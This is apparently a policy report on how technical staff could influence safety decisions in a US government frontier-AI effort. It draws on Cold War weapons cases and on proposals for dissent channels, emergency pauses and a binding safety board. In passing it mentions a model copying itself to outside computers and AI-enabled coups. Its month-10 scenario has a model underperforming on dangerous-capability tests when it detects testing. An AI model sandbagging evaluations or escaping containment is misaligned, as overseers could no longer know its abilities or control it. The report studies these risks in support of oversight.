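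None of the reported members of Clayton's force is a career engineer, but staff will probably draft much of its report because cabinet officers rarely have time to. If staff define which incidents count as serious, for example, that definition could stay in use long after the force ends.

### Whether the government trains a frontier model

As of early December 2026, no state-run program to train a frontier model is publicly known. The closest public effort is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads and officials have compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national initiative to build a scientific platform. The 297 projects in the mission's first-year group apply AI to science (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

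Genesis depends heavily on companies. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has promised about $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The contributors include Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, says a lack of money limits it. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. Gil has also had to dispute reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

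A secret program could exist, but a large one would be hard to hide for long. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, a lot of electricity, and researchers from a fairly small field, whose colleagues would notice if they disappeared. Smaller secret projects, such as adapting a company's model for an intelligence agency, would be much easier to hide.

### Forms a government effort could take

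Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a highly centralized state effort in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to bring the leading researchers into one secure, government-led project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with AI companies as partners, much like defense contractors. The same year, a congressional advisory commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes that recommendation as a sign that the government may seek more control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for public ownership because he thinks oligarchs should not control something so dangerous.

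*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, considered how to protect such a project and warned that American data centers and AI laboratories were badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage. The problem is real, but solving it would mean more compartments and fewer people able to check a test result. The A-12 program office used access rules to keep out the Pentagon's best cost analysts, and an AI project could do the same to evaluators.

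The government may never fully take over the AI companies, because they are so large and their AI work is so closely tied to the rest of their business. It might instead increase its control gradually, which some writers call soft nationalization. It could first require reports on large training runs, then place officials inside the laboratories, and later approve runs in advance or appoint board members. Most engineers would remain company employees. The mid-level officials with the most influence would probably be inspectors and liaison officers, especially if a run could not start without their approval.

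The White House accord is weaker than almost any of these steps because it is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to stop a training run. But the Pentagon already has some power over its suppliers through procurement, as Anthropic found.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is certainly misleading about where staff could go if they quit. A physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944 could not do the same work for a competitor, but an AI researcher who left a government project probably could, unless the government had closed the competitors down.

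### Six decisions and the means staff would have

The table applies the five means of influence (agenda, options, information, sign-off and execution) to an effort with no special safety law.

| Decision | Who would probably make it | Means available to staff | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Political leaders and company chiefs | Options, information | Leaders set the schedule |
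| Set evaluation thresholds | Program and laboratory managers, with leaders' approval | Agenda, options, execution | Leaders can raise a threshold once a model reaches it |
| Use the model inside the project | Program or laboratory managers | Information, execution, sign-off if the rules provide it | Pressure to speed up research |
| Deploy it to agencies or the military | Cabinet officers | Information, sign-off through existing legal and test reviews | Waivers and exemptions |
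| Pause training or use | Political leaders and company chiefs | Agenda, information | No authority to stop the work themselves |
| Negotiate with rivals | The president | Options, information | No regular place in the talks |

Staff would probably have the most influence over evaluation thresholds, because few cabinet officers can judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to. The people who write the test also decide how hard to try to elicit dangerous abilities. A weak test could make a model look safe without anyone lying about the result.

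Before any customer sees a model, the project may use it internally to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. A legislator would probably hear about a military deployment, but might never hear that a manager had given the model access to another computer system. Technical staff control many of these permissions directly, so they could restrict them without asking a cabinet officer.

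Talks with rivals are the hardest of the six for staff to influence. The White House said in September that an American-Chinese dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 20, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Officials who later define "major" could determine how much that promise covers.

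Engineers could also give negotiators something to offer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a team at an Energy Department laboratory, possibly Sandia, to develop ways of checking whether countries obey a treaty limiting AI. Devices built into chips might help, and so might measurements of energy use that reveal secret training runs. Kennedy found it easier to order locks on warheads in Europe because Sandia already had one that worked. A president who wants an AI agreement would similarly have more options if someone had already built the tools to verify it, though they would do little for a president who doesn't want one.

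### Reasons to expect influence

Few people can train and evaluate a frontier model. Aschenbrenner imagined moving a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure site. If even fifty of them refused to continue, replacing them could take months. Google's employees got the company out of Project Maven because it needed them. The Pentagon then found other suppliers, but a frontier AI project would have fewer to turn to.

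Technical teams would also be the first to see many hazards. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model could cause serious harm during training or internal use, when only the project's own people have access to it. For example, someone could steal the model, or it could copy itself to outside computers. Staff who learn of a hazard early can raise an alarm, but a manager who learns of it early can also hide it, as the A-12 program office hid its higher cost forecasts.

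The rules are still unsettled. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that AI companies' safety frameworks often left their risk thresholds vague or did not say which tests would detect a dangerous ability. A group like the one that drafted Directive 3000.09 could fill those gaps before leaders had strong opinions about the details, though the thresholds would have little value if nobody could enforce them.

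Technical staff may find outside allies more easily than Peurifoy did. OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. These evaluators could learn of a fault without a leak from an engineer, though the company might still limit what they can see or report. In Congress, Democrats had won at least 252 House seats and had at least 54 in the Senate when Novak wrote, with some races uncalled. From January 2027 they will control the committees that can question Trump's appointees. Opposition chairs have more reason to listen to a warning, but their involvement also makes it easier for the administration to call the warning partisan.

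### Reasons to expect little

The announced aim is to win. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help the United States deal with the other risks. If he is right that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous, delaying a model over an uncertain fault could make the world less safe. Staff who ask for a delay would have to answer that argument, and they may not have access to intelligence on China's progress.

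Leaders' existing aims are the best single predictor of whether staff succeed, so a safety request will fare better if it protects something those leaders want. Preventing theft of a model and finding out why a military system doesn't follow commands both fit the goal of staying ahead of China, while a warning that the whole race is too dangerous contradicts that goal.

Civil service protection has weakened at the level where it would matter most. Since the June 2026 reclassification of senior career jobs, an evaluation manager in a reclassified government job who delayed a model could be fired without an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, even if the law still forbade retaliation. A lower-ranking tester might have better protection but less access to anyone who could act.

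That order does not cover contractors' employees. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2013 law that protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," but that standard is hard to meet for an AI fault whose consequences experts disagree about. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The federal Office of Special Counsel has said it is "untested" whether existing whistleblower law covers dissent channels, the internal procedures employees use to formally disagree with a decision.

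Dependence on contractors also limits government staff. An official who tests a company's model needs the company's computers, documents and engineers. A company behind schedule might admit a fault late, as the A-12 builders did, and an official without independent access could not easily find the fault sooner. But a company can refuse terms that a civil servant would have to accept, so moving all the work into government could leave fewer people able to refuse.

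Short schedules make all of this harder. Peurifoy could spend years pressing for changes to weapons that stayed in service for decades. A two-year AI project might finish before an inspector general completed an audit, and by then its model might already have helped train the next one.

AI could also reduce the influence of staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that people trying to seize power have historically needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. If AI systems could do the work of these people and obeyed only a few leaders, such refusals would matter much less.

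AI could reduce staff's leverage in ordinary disputes as well as in coups. George W. Bush could not easily do without the officials who threatened to resign over his surveillance program. A leader who needed only six people to run an AI project could replace those who objected. Resignations would still be politically embarrassing if the public learned of them, but secrecy could prevent that. Staff are therefore likely to have more bargaining power early in an AI effort, before the systems can do much of the research.

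### Dissent channels, pauses and a binding board

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several safety features for a project under direct government control, though she does not claim that the government should create one. Some of her proposals would give staff powers that engineers in the earlier programs lacked.

A state AI effort could create a dissent channel that ends in a decision, modeled on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American nuclear power plants. There, a three-person panel, ideally of experts outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. Someone else can represent the employee to keep them anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Many other dissent channels only pass an opinion upward, so leaders have little obligation to respond.

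In 1989 a panel like this could have compared the estimates of Debbie D'Angelo, the A-12 cost analyst, with Captain Elberfeld's reports within weeks. Cheney might then have heard about a likely overrun months before he reassured Congress. But the panel members would have needed access to a special access program, so someone other than Elberfeld would have had to grant it. A similar panel would have helped the ThinThread team less, since a favorable audit had not persuaded Hayden.

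For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a faster route based on the government's CRITIC system, which sends urgent intelligence to the president and other officials simultaneously. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If Szilard's petition had qualified as an emergency, simultaneous delivery would have stopped Groves from holding it until August 1945, though it probably would not have changed Truman's mind.

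Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have a training run stopped by going to one designated person, a role that would rotate among senior staff. That person would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat was credible, a board and a senior official would be told about it a few hours later.

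Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage. She offers an alternative in which staff request a pause and one of those teams must review the request quickly. She prefers the immediate stop because even an hour's delay might matter in the worst case, though that case is speculative. Stopping a run is technically simple, and a short pause should set the project back relatively little if it has saved its progress.

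The proposal is less clear about what happens if nobody acts. Each extension of a pause needs approval from a more senior official, which suggests that work restarts by default. But the technical teams must make a safety case to the board before resuming, and the proposal lists resumption as a decision that might need a supermajority, which suggests that work stays stopped. A law setting up this system would have to specify the default, because it could decide the outcome.

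The SRAM missile stayed on alert for almost sixteen years partly because that was the default while officials delayed a decision. If Stan Spray or Peurifoy at Sandia could have taken it off alert for a day in 1974, the Air Force would probably have reversed the order at once, but a named official would have had to do so after hearing about the fault. If the missile had stayed off alert until a cabinet officer approved its return, Sandia's case would have reached the top about fifteen years sooner. Giving engineers that power over nuclear forces would also have been dangerous, since an enemy could have exploited a mistaken pause.

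Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding power to approve or refuse large training runs and certain internal uses of a model. Engineers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use and before giving the model wider access. The board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to elected leaders and their appointees. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that this boundary is unclear, because fear of a rival can affect how much technical risk people accept.

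Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this board with the Interim Committee of 1945, whose four scientific advisers were not full members and could not bind anyone. Giving them binding votes would not have helped Franck or Szilard. The advisers had endorsed military use, so their votes would have made the decision harder to reverse. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's own rule, the board would also have had no authority over whether to bomb Japan, because that was a strategic question.

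The board would have made more difference to SRAM, because the missile's safety in a fire was a technical question. An expert board with power over weapons already on alert might have ordered SRAM off alert in the 1970s, or at least forced the president to seek a change in the law.

The same board would still depend on the president and Congress. For one of her models, the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, the president nominates and the Senate confirms up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but need not accept them. A president could choose AI experts who see little danger, and experts disagree enough for such appointments to look reasonable. He could also ignore a ruling unless a court, Congress or the project's own staff enforced it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may be impossible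 to make convincing safety cases for very advanced models before somebody can train them, so a strict board might have to pause the project for a long time.

### A hypothetical fault in month 10

Suppose a company is training a frontier model under a secret government contract with a 24-month schedule. In month 10, its evaluation lead, who manages six people, finds that the model does worse on tests of dangerous abilities when it can tell that it is being tested, so her team no longer knows what the model can do. She thinks fixing this and retesting will take four months. The project plans to let the model write code for its successor in month 12, and the government will start using the model in month 24.

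The table adds the delays from earlier cases to month 10. The comparisons are rough because the cases are few and involved very different technology.

| Route | Earlier case | Time taken | Decision | Repair finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off, with a threat to resign | Justice Department lawyers, after refusing | About 10 days | Month 10 | Month 14 |
| Sign-off on new designs | Sandia's new weapons | 2 years, including engineering | By month 34 | Month 34 |
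| Sponsor | Minuteman | About 1 year | Month 22 | Month 26 |
| Sponsor | NATO locks | 1.5 years | Month 28 | Month 32 |
| Outside ally who reaches a cabinet secretary | SRAM, from Glenn's visit to Cheney's first order | About 13 months | Month 23 | Month 27 |
| Outside ally who can only recommend | ThinThread, from complaint to final audit | 27 months | Month 37 | None, because the agency did not adopt the system |

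Only the first route produces a decision before the model starts work on its successor. It is also the least typical, because an unknown evaluation lead, unlike those lawyers, would have little leverage in threatening to resign. Her refusal would carry weight if the rules required her signature before internal use could begin in month 12. If she had to persuade the project to create that rule after finding the fault, she would probably be too late.

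A sponsor who worked as quickly as McNamara did on Minuteman would get her a decision two months before the government's start date. By then the model would have been writing its successor's code for ten months. An ally like Glenn would take about as long. The delays could be shorter for AI because engineers can change software faster than missile silos. She could also rerun the test in front of a doubtful official, while Peurifoy could not burn a live bomb. But the official might reply that a few poor scores do not prove the model is hiding anything.

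In month 10, she should refuse to sign, give a senior sponsor a written account of the fault, and ask permission to brief a cleared congressional committee, instead of waiting for each route to fail before trying the next. If the project is a Pentagon special access program, she would need that permission before handing over program material, so waiting until month 20 to start would be a mistake. She should also offer a compromise between full use and a four-month halt. For example, from month 12 the model might write code only on isolated computers, with engineers checking every change before it reached the successor.

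Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the lead could stop further training the same day, and the board could decide within hours or days whether to resume it. Internal use could not begin in month 12 without the board's approval, though the board might decide that isolated computers were safe enough and approve it anyway. If the board ordered the repair, the project would lose a sixth of its schedule, and leaders who thought China was three months behind would see that as giving up their lead. Her strongest argument to them would be that a model that performs differently when tested might also perform differently in the military operation they wanted it for.
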